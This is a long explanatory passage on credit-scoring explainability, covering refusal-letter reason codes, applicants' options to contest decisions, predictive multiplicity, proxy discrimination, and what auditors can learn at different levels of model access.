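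That figure comes from Zest AI's own work with lenders and is a comparison with their older models, so it doesn't show that an unrestricted model would approve more people than an explainable boosting machine or a constrained XGBoost model. Some of the gain in inclusion may come from better data. FinRegLab notes that about a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, and that lenders can add information such as bank account cash flow to an ordinary regression.

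Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise, adding a boosted-tree correction to the prediction of a logistic regression. They called a prediction "ML-driven" if the correction was large relative to the regression's output. In the East African data, the share of ML-driven predictions was 18 percentage points higher for rural than for urban people, and 32 points higher for people with at most primary education than for those with more. The share was almost the same for men and women.

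This suggests that predictions for less advantaged groups may depend more on the part of the model that is hardest to explain. But the measure probably exaggerates the difference. A correction of 0.05 counts as ML-driven if the regression predicts a 10% chance of having an account, but not if it predicts 60%. Predictions for groups with fewer bank accounts will therefore tend to be classified as ML-driven even when their corrections are no larger.

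### The dispute between vendors

Equifax and Zest AI disagree about whether lenders should constrain their models, and each recommends the approach it sells. Equifax sells a monotonic network, while Zest AI sells machine-learning lending models with explanations based on Shapley values.

McBurnett and colleagues argue that unconstrained models give consumers nonsensical reasons. In one of their networks, a larger overdue amount raised a consumer's credit score. They also found that 99.79% of the reasons from an unconstrained network differed in content or order from those of NeuroDecision. This figure is weaker evidence because NeuroDecision's reasons serve as the standard of correctness, and two networks that work differently can have different correct reasons.

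Zest AI replies that choosing a more interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy". Koklev's results contradict this for monotonic constraints on large datasets. McBurnett and colleagues found little loss on a European lender's data, where NeuroDecision and XGBoost differed by about 0.0015 in AUC, though NeuroDecision's vendor ran that test itself.

Zest AI also argues that lenders use computers to work out reasons even for simple models, since nobody can look at a formula with dozens of features and see which mattered. This is partly true, as the choice of reference applicant and the pair term showed, but the calculation for an additive model is much easier to check.

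To validate its method, Zest AI replaced the features behind each stated reason with values from approved borrowers. For recent delinquencies, the score improved by 28% on average and the reason fell 13 places in the ranking. The fall in rank is weak evidence, because a feature that matches approved borrowers will usually get a small Shapley value in a comparison with them. The better score is stronger evidence, but Zest AI gives no results for reasons that were not in the letters.

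A lender can combine the two approaches by constraining its model to rule out perverse effects and using Shapley values to rank the reasons, as McBurnett and colleagues do.

### What the model still does not disclose

A complete set of curves, like the Federal Reserve's scorecard, doesn't show why a feature predicts default. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces another additive model, warns that learned rules may reflect bias, measurement errors or data collection methods, and that users should not treat them as causes. A feature may also be a proxy for something else, and other additive models of similar accuracy could have quite different curves.

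The stated factors also don't show the choices made in building the model. In an example from FinRegLab, a developer with four similar measures of a person's credit limits might keep two without knowing exactly what risk each captures. Lenders often thoroughly document the features they include, but generally not the ones they leave out.

The training data also reflects earlier lending decisions. A lender sees repayments only from people it approved, so it has to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. Developers may give extra weight to rare defaults or small groups of borrowers. These choices affect the curves but aren't visible in them. The curves also don't show why a lender refuses people at a 20% risk instead of 25%.

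The applicant may not see the curves either, because a lender can satisfy Regulation B with four short phrases whether its model is fully readable or a black box.

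## What an affected person can do with the disclosed factors

People who receive a list of reasons can use it to look for an error in their data, improve their chances next time, or show that the decision was wrong. Each use requires different information, and the list supplies only part of it.

| Use | What the person needs | What a list of factors supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an error in the data | The values the lender recorded | The names of some features to check |
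| Getting approved next time | A change that works, its size, and a lender that still uses the same model | Areas to work on, often without a direction |
| Showing that the decision was wrong | Evidence that the lender misjudged this person | Hints about what evidence to look for |

People seeking recourse accept that the lender judged them correctly and try to become a better risk, while those contesting a decision believe they would have repaid and want it reversed. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Alice Huang and Thomas Grote point out that the two groups seldom need the same facts. Recourse depends on features that people can change, such as savings, but a challenge often depends on features that the lender should not have used and that people can't easily change, such as race or sex. Lenders also have less reason to help with a challenge, since it may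 expose a mistake.

### Finding an error in the record

Applicants need the recorded values to find an error, but a list of factor names doesn't include them. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König note that lenders combine details from the application with their own account data and with outside records such as court judgments. Applicants typically know only the details they entered.

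A counterfactual sometimes exposes the error, as it could for the home buyer whose bank had the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. But Huang and Grote argue that no method of choosing counterfactuals can reliably pick the one that reveals the error, because such errors tend to be random. The mistake may also be in the formula for the ratio, and then the debts and income on file would look correct.

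The applicant also has to know which organisation holds the record, and a recent Italian case shows how unclear this can be. An employee of the postal company Poste Italiane applied for one of its BancoPosta loans, for which Deutsche Bank was the lender. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* reports her complaint that the bank, when it refused her, entered her financial commitments and net income on a platform that some Poste staff could read. The bank told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that applicants learn only the final outcome, through Poste, and see none of the credit analysis. A free-text field lets the bank tell Poste its reasons so that Poste can explain them.

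The companies' contracts treated each as handling data on the other's behalf. On 7 October 2026 the Garante found that both were controllers in their own right, so each should have named the other as a recipient of the data in its privacy notice. Poste's notice had never mentioned Deutsche Bank, according to Rijo's *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (2026). The Garante fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000. Imgpress' *Prestiti BancoPosta sanzione di 48mila euro a Poste Italiane* (2026) describes the violations as breaches of the duty to tell loan applicants how their data would be used.

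Kerry Thornhill's Contestability article infers that people who want to check their file, or to dispute a lender's ceiling on existing debts, must first learn whom to ask. A notice that names both companies would help. But the Garante did not find that anyone had automated the decision, and it did not assess whether the applicant had received adequate reasons. The case therefore provides evidence about privacy notices but little about what a refusal letter must contain. Both companies also erased her data during the investigation. She had asked for erasure, but an applicant who wanted to challenge the refusal would have needed those records.

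### Improving the chances next time

A list of reasons usually omits the direction and size of the change that would bring approval, and a counterfactual that includes both can still be bad advice. Huang and Grote add that recourse puts the burden on the applicant, which is misleading if the lender made the mistake. Suppose a lender's file still shows a car loan that the applicant paid off in the spring. If the applicant responds to "debts too high" by paying down other loans, they will spend money on a problem that correcting the record might have solved. It makes sense for applicants to check the lender's data before acting on the advice.

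An applicant who doesn't know what to do next may ask a bank employee, but the employee may not know either. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used automated systems in their jobs. Five worked in finance, as bankers, branch managers or loan officers, and had to explain automated underwriting systems' loan decisions to customers. Recurring problems across the group included unclear outputs, decisions that workers could not explain, and attempts to change an outcome by trial and error. The researchers conclude that staff in this position need explanations they can pass on and alternatives to offer the customer.

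The interviews lasted about an hour and a half and took place at work, where participants demonstrated the systems they used. They give a good picture of the problem but can't show how common it is, because Lee and colleagues recruited only five finance workers, through university mailing lists and flyers. The study included no interviews with customers, so it doesn't measure how often people understand their refusal notices, act on them or trust them too much.

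### What makes a decision wrong

To show that a decision was wrong, people need a standard of correctness. Freiesleben and colleagues use the decision-maker's own aims, because applicants settle most disputes by negotiating with the organisation rather than going to court. For example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. If an applicant can show that a decision fails to serve that aim, the bank should want to correct it.

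They define three decisions about the same person, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal:

Normatively correct decision: d* = y

Epistemically correct decision: d(x) = 1 if P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ, otherwise 0

Actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Here y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not. The true features are x, and P(Y = 1 | X = x) is the actual chance of repayment for people with those features. The threshold τ reflects how much risk the lender accepts. In the last line, p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance of repayment and x̃ is the data on file, and either can be wrong.

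Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than an 80% estimated chance of repaying. An applicant has a monthly income of $3,000, recorded debt payments of $1,050 a month and one late payment in the past year. The model estimates a 76% chance of repayment, so the lender refuses the loan. Its letter lists a high debt-to-income ratio and a recent delinquency.

If 85% of people with the applicant's true features repay, the refusal is epistemically incorrect, even if this applicant would later have lost their job and defaulted. If only 75% repay, the refusal is epistemically correct, but it is still normatively incorrect if this applicant would have repaid. Nobody can know on the day of the decision whether the applicant would repay, so applicants usually have to argue about probabilities.

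These definitions don't cover whether the lender's aims and threshold are justified. An applicant who thinks that 80% is too strict, or that the model relies on data shaped by past discrimination, has an ethical objection that the framework excludes by design.

### What a suspicious explanation can prove

Applicants often become suspicious because an explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from the German credit data, in which a model rejected a request to borrow 1,344. The closest counterfactual that changed a single feature was a request for 1,382, so the applicant would have received the loan by asking for 38 more.

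This result conflicts with the ordinary expectations that lenders should treat nearly identical applicants alike (continuity) and that asking for more money should not improve one's chances (a form of monotonicity). The applicant might reasonably conclude that the refusal was a mistake.

But the conflict doesn't show which decision was mistaken. If the two requests deserve the same answer and received different ones, one of the answers must be wrong. It could be the refusal at 1,344, but it could equally be the approval at 1,382. The researchers prove that this kind of conflict establishes only what they call "somewhere contestability", meaning that the model makes a wrong decision for some profile close to the applicant's:

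there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x̃‖ < ε and d̂(x′) ≠ d(x′)

Here ε sets how close the profile must be. Most models make errors on profiles close to most people's, so such an error is weak evidence about any one refusal.

A conflict with monotonicity alone proves even less. LIME also indicated that a larger request would help this applicant. If a straight-line explanation fits the model closely enough and has the wrong slope, at least one of the model's nearby probability estimates must be wrong, but perhaps not by enough to change a decision. In one of the paper's constructed cases, a person's true chance of repaying is 60%, the model estimates 80%, and the threshold is 50%. The model's estimates fall as the true chances rise, but it still makes the right decision for this person and everyone nearby.

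The expectations can also be wrong. A lender may properly approve an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old with an otherwise identical record, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. A very high income may come with unstable self-employment.

The researchers reach a similar conclusion about anchors, the rules that cover an applicant and nearly always lead to the same decision. A small decision tree refused all 83 people in its training data who had a certain checking-account status and wanted a loan of more than 31.5 months. Ten of them also met a rule, based on savings, that the researchers offer as a common-sense reason for approval. The argument is less secure here, because if everyone with such savings should get the loan, the tree was wrong about those ten people themselves, not just about some similar applicant. The paper's counterexample avoids this problem by using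 a person who does not meet the common-sense rule. In practice, though, applicants can seldom prove that such a rule has no exceptions.

The German credit example probably also overstates how often such oddities occur in lending. The researchers let the decision tree grow without limits, and it was right 68% of the time. Approving every applicant would have been right about 70% of the time, so a lender that tested its model properly would be unlikely to use this tree.

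Huang and Grote distinguish information that is sufficient to overturn a decision from information that shows a serious possibility of error and should trigger a review. The person who could have borrowed 1,382 has a good case for a review. Triggering a review is a more realistic use for most explanations than overturning a decision, provided the lender has someone who can carry out the review.

### Three kinds of evidence for a reversal

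Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The invented applicant, whom the lender refused and whose estimated chance of repayment was 76%, might have any of them.

The simplest case is an incorrect feature value. Suppose the recorded debt payments of $1,050 include $300 for a car loan that the applicant has already paid off. With the correct figure of $750, the model estimates an 84% chance of repayment, which is above the threshold. If the applicant can prove the correct figure, the lender should approve the loan. The formal result assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right data. That is a strong assumption, but a lender that rejected it would cast doubt on its own model. The letter helps because it lists debt payments as a factor, but the applicant needs the recorded figure to notice the error and must rerun the model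 to learn that the error changed the decision.

If the data are accurate, the applicant may be able to appeal to predictive multiplicity. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which sets the starting point for the computer's random numbers. The lender could repeat its own training procedure with other reasonable choices and keep the models that perform well enough. Suppose it trains 100 models, of which 60 refuse this applicant and 40 approve. If refusal is the correct decision, 40 models are wrong. If approval is correct, 60 are wrong. Either way, the procedure has at least a 40% chance of producing a model that misjudges this applicant:

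P(wrong decision) ≥ min{ P(approval), P(refusal) }

Such a split can arise when all the estimates are close to the threshold, say between 78% and 82%, or when they are widely spread, say from 50% to 95%. The researchers want lenders to draw the models at random and independently of the applicant's data. They also show that small samples tend to understate the disagreement. If the true split were even and the lender trained only two models, their decisions would match half the time, so the bound would average 25% instead of 50%.

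The 40% describes the training procedure, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. The split among the models doesn't establish whether the refusal was right, but it does show that the lender has little basis for confidence in it. That seems a better argument for human review than for automatic approval. Even if all 100 models agreed, the refusal could still be wrong, since they learned from the same records and could share the same mistake. A list of factors contains no information about whether the models agree or share a mistake.

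The applicant may also have what the researchers call overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model never considered. Suppose the debt figure is accurate and nearly all the models refuse, but the late payment was caused by a computer failure at the applicant's bank, which has confirmed this in writing. The record is correct, but the late payment is weak evidence of whether this person will repay. Otherwise similar people with no late payments might repay 86% of the time. The lender's letter is more useful in this case because "recent delinquency" shows the applicant what to explain.

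The argument for considering such evidence rests on the principle of total evidence, the idea that people should base their beliefs on everything relevant they know. The researchers support it with a theorem that ideal models with more features never make more wrong decisions on average. As stated, the theorem is false for some decision thresholds. Suppose 85% of a group would repay a loan, and the lender approves people whose chance of repaying is at least 80%. The lender approves everyone and is wrong about 15% of them. Then it learns a fact that divides the group into equal halves, with repayment rates of 95% and 75%. It now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 40% of the whole group.

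The theorem does hold for a threshold of 50%. At other thresholds, a similar result holds if one weights errors by their cost. An 80% threshold makes sense for a lender that loses as much on one default as it earns on four good loans. For every 100 people in the example, using the new fact lowers the cost of the lender's errors from 60 to 47.5. Extra evidence therefore helps the lender on average, but not necessarily the applicants.

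Overruling evidence is also the hardest kind to use. The lender has no model that includes the letter from the applicant's bank, so the applicant has to argue that the letter raises the chance of repayment enough to change the decision, and the two sides end up negotiating. Applicants will submit only favourable evidence, but the principle of total evidence also applies to unfavourable facts. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should be most open to new evidence when the model performs poorly or its prediction for the applicant is uncertain.

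The researchers argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence through its rights to an explanation and to express a view. However, the regulation does not mention comparisons between models, and they acknowledge that training extra models and answering every submission could considerably burden lenders.

### A right to test the system

The applicant can get some of this evidence only by running the lender's model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if" access, which would let people test a limited set of alternative inputs. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a legal right to such access. People could change the inputs and see whether the outcome changed, without seeing inside the model. They could do this before filing a lawsuit or hiring a lawyer. For high-risk decisions, a licensed representative would run the tests.

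Stewart argues that refusal notices solve only one of five problems, by telling people something about why they were refused. People may still lack evidence to check the reasons, a forum that will hear a challenge, a clear standard for winning one, or a remedy if they win. To study the role of evidence, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over automated decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including credit, employment and housing.

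| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate, resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six cases that failed despite full access involved online platforms with immunity under Section 230, a US law that shields them from many claims over users' content. No evidence about the algorithm could have changed the outcome of those cases.

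The large gap between 9% and the other rates doesn't show that access causes success, and Stewart doesn't claim that it does. People with strong cases are more likely to find good lawyers and obtain evidence. Stewart's coding also contributes to the gap. Borderline cases were recorded as partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system and as no access if their claims were general, so the measure of access partly reflects how strong the case already was. Only 11 cases without access had ended. Success also included settlements of $50,000 or more, which don't establish that a decision was wrong.

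A right to run tests is also less useful to people who don't know what to test. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who failed to get service jobs that used a personality test. He needed to know whether a better score would have got him an interview. An employer could instead have told him, truthfully but unhelpfully, that a doctorate would have changed the result. Even if he had learned that a better score would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that the illness did not affect his work. He had past job reports to support the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

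The number of possible tests also grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A model might still reject an applicant if she were white or if she were a man, but approve her if she were a white man. With three characteristics that each have two values, there are seven combinations to try, and with ten there are 1,023. An organisation that picks the counterfactuals could avoid the damaging ones. Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose their own queries, and to be able to rely on any relevant result, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. They accept a limit on the number of queries, because unlimited access could reveal both the model and private information.

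They endorse the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's suggestion that applicants should have access to case workers, who could help them use a limited number of queries well. A case worker who knew the model and had seen earlier disputes could have asked Behm about his health and suggested testing the personality score. Case workers would probably help many applicants more than a better-worded letter would, but they would also cost much more.

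A test of the model still shows only how the model behaves. If the model approves the invented applicant with the correct debt figure, that is good evidence that the refusal was wrong. Approval with a higher income instead gives the person advice for a future application. No query can show how significant the computer failure was, because the model has no input for it.

### Whether people are owed a justification

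In a 2022 paper, Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation because people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". As Huang and Grote describe the argument, people need to understand the rules behind important decisions to pursue their goals under those rules and challenge decisions about them. On this view, an explanation is valuable for what people can do with it, so one that supports neither recourse nor a challenge has largely failed.

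Critics reply that such a right would demand more openness from algorithms than society expects of human institutions, and that most people lack the statistical knowledge to use the information. Some would rather have independent bodies check that systems are safe, as regulators do for medicines. Huang and Grote respond that this would leave individuals with no active part in decisions about their own lives. The two approaches seem compatible, since a regulator can approve a model that still misjudges a particular applicant.

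Górski agrees that people need something they can act on, but doubts that a technical explanation can provide it. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. Judges have to set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, but nobody expects them to describe the neurons that fired during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert must do more than report the expert's conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

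Górski also cites research in which tools such as SHAP and LIME highlighted the passages that had most influenced a system's classification of a text, and lawyers were unsure how to interpret the highlights. This supports the claim that explanations designed for developers don't suit other readers. It is weaker evidence about refusal letters, which already translate the numbers into phrases.

In the case of the invented applicant, the lender might justify its decision by saying that it limits debt payments to 30% of income because borrowers above that level default much more often, and that the applicant's payments come to 35%. The applicant could then correct the figure, as before. They could also dispute the limit, question the evidence for it or argue that it should not apply to them, all of which would be harder if they were told only "debt payments too high". A justification would therefore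 help the applicant challenge the lender's standards, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave such challenges outside their framework.

However, a lender can write a good justification for a decision even if the model based it on other factors. If the score depended mainly on where the applicant shops, an argument about debt payments could be reasonable and lawful but irrelevant to how the model produced the score. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, with logical rules to keep them accurate. That would make justifications easier to produce, but the applicant would still need an accurate list of the factors to know whether a justification reflected the real basis for the decision.

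## What an auditor needs that a list of factors does not give

While an applicant wants to know about one decision, an auditor has to judge the system that made it and all its other decisions, including the approvals.

| | Affected person | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was this decision right, and what can I do now? | Does the system work accurately and lawfully for all applicants? |
| Unit of analysis | One decision | Every decision, or a representative sample |
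| Access | The letter, and sometimes their own data | Anything from past decisions to the code and training data |
| Expertise | Usually none | Statistics, machine learning and the relevant law |
| Confidentiality | Free to share whatever the lender sends | Can accept a duty of secrecy |
| Test of success | Finds an error, gets approved later or wins a reversal | Finds the problems that exist, and has evidence for a clean result |

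Lenders keep letters short partly because applicants could pass the details on to competitors or use them to game the model. Neither concern is a good reason to give the same short list to an auditor who is bound by confidentiality.

### A proxy that no single letter reveals

Suppose a lender approves applicants only if they have no recent late payments and at least three years in their current job. Its model never receives applicants' sex. A thousand men and a thousand women apply. In each group, 80% have no recent late payments, but 90% of the men and only 60% of the women have at least three years in their job, perhaps because more of the women took time out to care for children. For simplicity, assume that time in the job is unrelated to late payments.

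| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 480 |
| Refused for late payments only | 180 | 120 |
| Refused for length of employment only | 80 | 320 |
| Refused for both | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All 800 refusal letters can be accurate even though the lender approves women at two thirds of the rate for men. A man and a woman who have both been in their jobs a short time get the same letter for the same reason. But women are half of all applicants and 80% of those with less than three years in their job, so length of employment acts as a proxy for sex.

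A counterfactual that changed only the applicant's sex would not reveal this, because sex is not an input to the model. An auditor who collected all 800 letters would see that 500 listed length of employment, but not that 400 of those went to women. Even an auditor who knew the sex of everyone refused could not tell whether women were refused at a higher rate than men. If about 1,860 women had applied instead of 1,000, the same 520 refusals would give a refusal rate of 28%, equal to the men's. The auditor therefore needs data on the people the lender approved.

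Auditors usually summarise such data with an impact ratio:

impact ratio = approval rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ approval rate of the most successful group

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes the main US yardstick in employment, the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The ratio here is 0.48 ÷ 0.72, or 0.67, so it fails.

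A low ratio doesn't prove that the lender broke the law. As FinRegLab summarises the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender could defend a neutral criterion by showing that it served a legitimate business need and that a less harmful criterion could not reasonably meet that need. To assess that defence, an auditor has to know how well length of employment predicts repayment and whether another feature would predict it equally well, but the letters don't include this information.

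The CFPB no longer recognises disparate-impact claims under ECOA, though some state laws still do. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that favours stricter financial regulation, told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect discrimination through proxies. The example supports the statistical point, since nobody can find the gap between 72% and 48% without comparing the groups, whatever legal claims are available.

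The comparison can be hard because, outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or sex. Auditors may have to match the records to another source, as the Federal Reserve did for its 2007 study, or estimate each applicant's race or sex from details such as name and address.

### Whether explanations help people notice discrimination

Even an explanation that lists the proxy may not alert its reader to the bias. In a 2024 experiment by Navita Goyal and colleagues, people made decisions with the help of a biased model, which used a protected characteristic directly for some participants and a proxy for others. Explanations helped people notice the direct bias but not the indirect one. They also tended to make people agree more with the model's biased predictions in both cases. For indirect bias, it helped to tell participants about the bias or about the link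 between the proxy and the protected characteristic. An explanation of a single decision does not contain that link, because it is a fact about the population.

Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl found a related problem the same year, using a model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Explanations that highlighted words did not help participants tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. Participants overrode more of its stereotyped predictions when the highlighted words were obviously about gender, but tended to go along with its stereotyped errors when the words looked relevant to the job.

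"Length of employment" looks relevant to a loan, so a reader of the invented lender's letters would probably react as the second group did. Neither experiment tested professional auditors, who know more about proxies. But an auditor who suspected that length of employment was a proxy would still need the approval rates to confirm it.

### Cooperative and adversarial settings

So far, the lender in the example has been honest and has had only one possible explanation to give. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg consider an explainer who has several explanations to choose from and something to lose.

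Automated decisions may be explained in cooperative or adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing. For example, a company that builds a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it has every reason to give them the most helpful explanations it can. In an adversarial setting, the parties' interests conflict. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it benefits from an explanation that is hard to challenge. Most research on explanation methods implicitly assumes a cooperative setting, while most legal duties to explain apply in adversarial ones.

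The bank doesn't have to lie. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only various reasonable ways of summarising what it did. The bank can influence the result through its choice of explanation method, the method's settings, the model itself and the reference data. Their experiments illustrate how much these choices can matter:

- Four methods explained one prediction about whether a person earned more than $50,000. SHAP gave a large share to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave most weight to capital gains.
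- On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions. The SHAP values could still differ for a patient about whom the two models agreed.
- On German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.
- On breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a model that was right 96% of the time were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels, which was right 36% of the time.

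The last result should worry auditors most, because someone who reviewed only the explanations might not notice that a model had learned nothing useful. The experiments cover a few people and small public datasets, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens in lending.

A lender can easily make a proxy less visible by changing the reference group. Suppose a lender uses a points system that gives 100 points for three years in the job, and refuses a part-time worker who lacks them. Three quarters of all applicants have the 100 points, so she falls 75 points short of their average. If only 60% of part-time workers have them, she falls 60 points short of that group's average. If she also falls 70 points short on recent credit inquiries in both comparisons, length of employment is the main reason in the first and the second reason in the other, and the lender could defend either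 comparison.

Providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately, but Bordt and colleagues stress that ordinary choices already give them enough freedom.

An auditor might check the explanations against the model, which requires submitting applications and seeing the results. Bordt and colleagues point out that an auditor with this access can test the decisions directly, and they conclude that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless". For example, the auditor could run a chosen set of applications through the model and compare approval rates for men and women. The auditor learns more by designing the test because the lender has no interest in choosing explanations that expose discrimination.

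Some auditors have to check the reasons a lender gives in its letters to applicants, because Regulation B requires those reasons to be accurate. Auditors can also use these explanations to decide where to start when a model has hundreds of features. In both cases, though, their evidence comes from running the model.

### How far documentation and validation narrow the choice

Lenders can reply that they choose their explanation method, reference group and reason codes while developing the model, so they can't switch methods for an applicant who seems likely to sue.

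Lenders also test the reasons they choose. FinRegLab describes a procedure, similar to Zest AI's, in which the lender replaces the features behind each stated reason with those of several randomly chosen strong applicants and checks that the predicted risk falls. In FinRegLab's earlier example, replacing the card delinquencies with a clean record makes high utilisation the main reason, with a Shapley value of 0.23. The lender then repeats the test for reasons left out of the letter, to see whether any would have improved the score more. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test doesn't reveal the true reasons, because a high risk can show up in several related features at once.

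Banks also usually separate these tasks. Business staff answer for the model's risks, a compliance or risk team independently validates the model, and internal auditors check the work of both.

One of Bordt and colleagues' own arguments strengthens the reply. They think explanations can build trust in a long relationship, where the explainer expects a false answer to be discovered eventually, but not in a single exchange. An applicant may deal with a bank only once, but an examiner returns and can compare this year's documents with last year's.

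These duties narrow the lender's discretion without removing it. Validation can eliminate a bad method, but in the FinRegLab and Stanford experiment, tools that passed the tests still shared fewer than half of their reasons. A lender could choose, from the good methods, the one whose reasons caused it the least trouble overall. Bordt and colleagues argue that even an auditor with all the code and data would struggle to show that a particular model design was wrong, and that documentation may only create an appearance of objectivity. Asking lenders to record which methods and reference groups they had tried, and how the reasons differed, would help an auditor judge whether the rejected alternatives would have produced "substantially similar" results, as Regulation B requires of methods other than its two examples.

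### Checking explanations from the outside

Applicants could pool their letters and look for contradictions without the lender's cooperation. In 2024, Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg analysed a setting in which an auditor or a group of users collects decisions with their explanations and checks whether they are consistent. The auditor cannot look inside the model or choose the cases, which come from the population of applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this check can require an enormous number of cases, especially when the model has many features.

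A local explanation is hard to test because it describes the model only near one applicant, so the auditor needs decisions about other people in the same small region. Suppose that, on each feature, the region covers a range that includes half of all applicants. With ten unrelated features, the region contains 0.5¹⁰ of applicants, or about one in a thousand, and with twenty it contains about one in a million. In the twenty-feature case, an auditor with a million pooled letters would expect to find about one other person to whom the explanation applied. Real credit features are correlated, so the true share would be larger, but a model may also have hundreds of features.

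If nobody in the sample falls in the region, the lender could have made up the explanation without contradicting the sample. Collecting more letters is therefore a poor substitute for access to the model. The result doesn't apply to an auditor who can submit invented applicants close to a real one, and it doesn't imply that lenders make up explanations.

An auditor with access could also check the kind of limit on complexity that Günther and colleagues want lenders to disclose, such as the depth of a tree or a rule that risk never falls as late payments rise. Applicants can't check this themselves. If the auditor confirmed and published such a limit, every applicant could safely infer more from their own letter.

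### What each level of access allows

Audits differ greatly in what the auditor gets to see. The table continues the example of the lender with the three-year rule.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions, with each applicant's sex | The lender approves 72% of men and 48% of women | Which feature causes the gap |
| Repeated queries | With three years in the job for everyone, the model would approve 80% of each group | How the model treats cases nobody tried |
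| The model's weights or rules | The model uses two rules and nothing else | Whether another rule would predict repayment as well |
| Training data and code | A model that used total years in work would be as accurate, and would approve 72% of men and 69% of women | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Documentation | The developers considered total years in work and rejected it | Whether the documents are complete and accurate |

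An auditor can find a disparity from past decisions alone, and can test its cause by querying the model. In the example, giving everyone three years in the job would lead to 80 more approvals for men and 320 more for women, which would eliminate the gap. The auditor should also confirm that the queried model is the one in use. As FinRegLab notes, a lender may apply other rules or have staff review a score, so testing only the scoring model can miss part of the process.

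Queries are less useful for showing that a model never does something. An auditor could try thousands of applicants without meeting a rare combination on which the model behaves badly. An auditor with the model's weights can search for such combinations systematically and, if the model is small, can sometimes rule them out. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone are therefore not enough for a rigorous audit of an AI system. They also recommended giving auditors information such as the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. A developer can protect its trade secrets by providing access on its own premises or through a controlled connection, without handing over a copy.

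With the training data and code, the auditor can refit the model to find out whether the lender could have reduced the disparity without losing accuracy. In the invented example, using total years in work would raise the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy, which would seriously weaken the lender's defence of its three-year rule. The Federal Reserve's study depended on this kind of refitting. However, the auditor can't tell from the lender's records whether the 320 women refused solely because of their short time in the job would have repaid, since the lender never lent to them.

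Documentation can explain choices that cannot be seen in the finished model, but the lender writes it, so an auditor should check it against the code. Bordt and colleagues warn that such checks take considerable staff and money. Retraining a system built by a large team may be very difficult even with every file. More access therefore mainly helps auditors who have the time and skill to use it.

### Reason codes as a monitoring tool

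An auditor can learn more from many lists of factors than from one. FinRegLab reports that some lenders analyse how often each reason appears across all their refusals. If a few reasons dominate, the model may rely heavily on a small set of features. If two models give different mixes of reasons for the same applicants, they are probably assessing those applicants differently. A sudden shift in the mix after a model goes into use may mean that the applicants have changed, for example because of a new marketing campaign, or that the model is responding badly to new economic conditions. Some lenders also check whether similar applicants are given the same reasons when they are refused.

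In the example, 500 of the 800 letters (63%) list length of employment. It appears in 77% of the women's letters and 36% of the men's. This difference would give an auditor good reason to investigate the three-year rule. FinRegLab also mentions that regulators and public interest groups can use notices to decide where to look for violations of fair lending law.

But a lender could refuse women twice as often as men and still give both groups the same mix of reasons. The mix also depends on how the lender groups its features. If it reported length of employment and income under one code, a difference between the reasons given to men and women could shrink or disappear. Reason codes can help an auditor decide what to test, but the auditor still needs approval rates to find out whether a group is worse off.

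### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires some employers to obtain that comparison. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers using such a tool must have had an independent bias audit within the past year and must publish a summary. According to Barach, the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios. These would have immediately revealed the invented lender's gap, but the law sets no passing threshold and doesn't require employers to act on a bad result.

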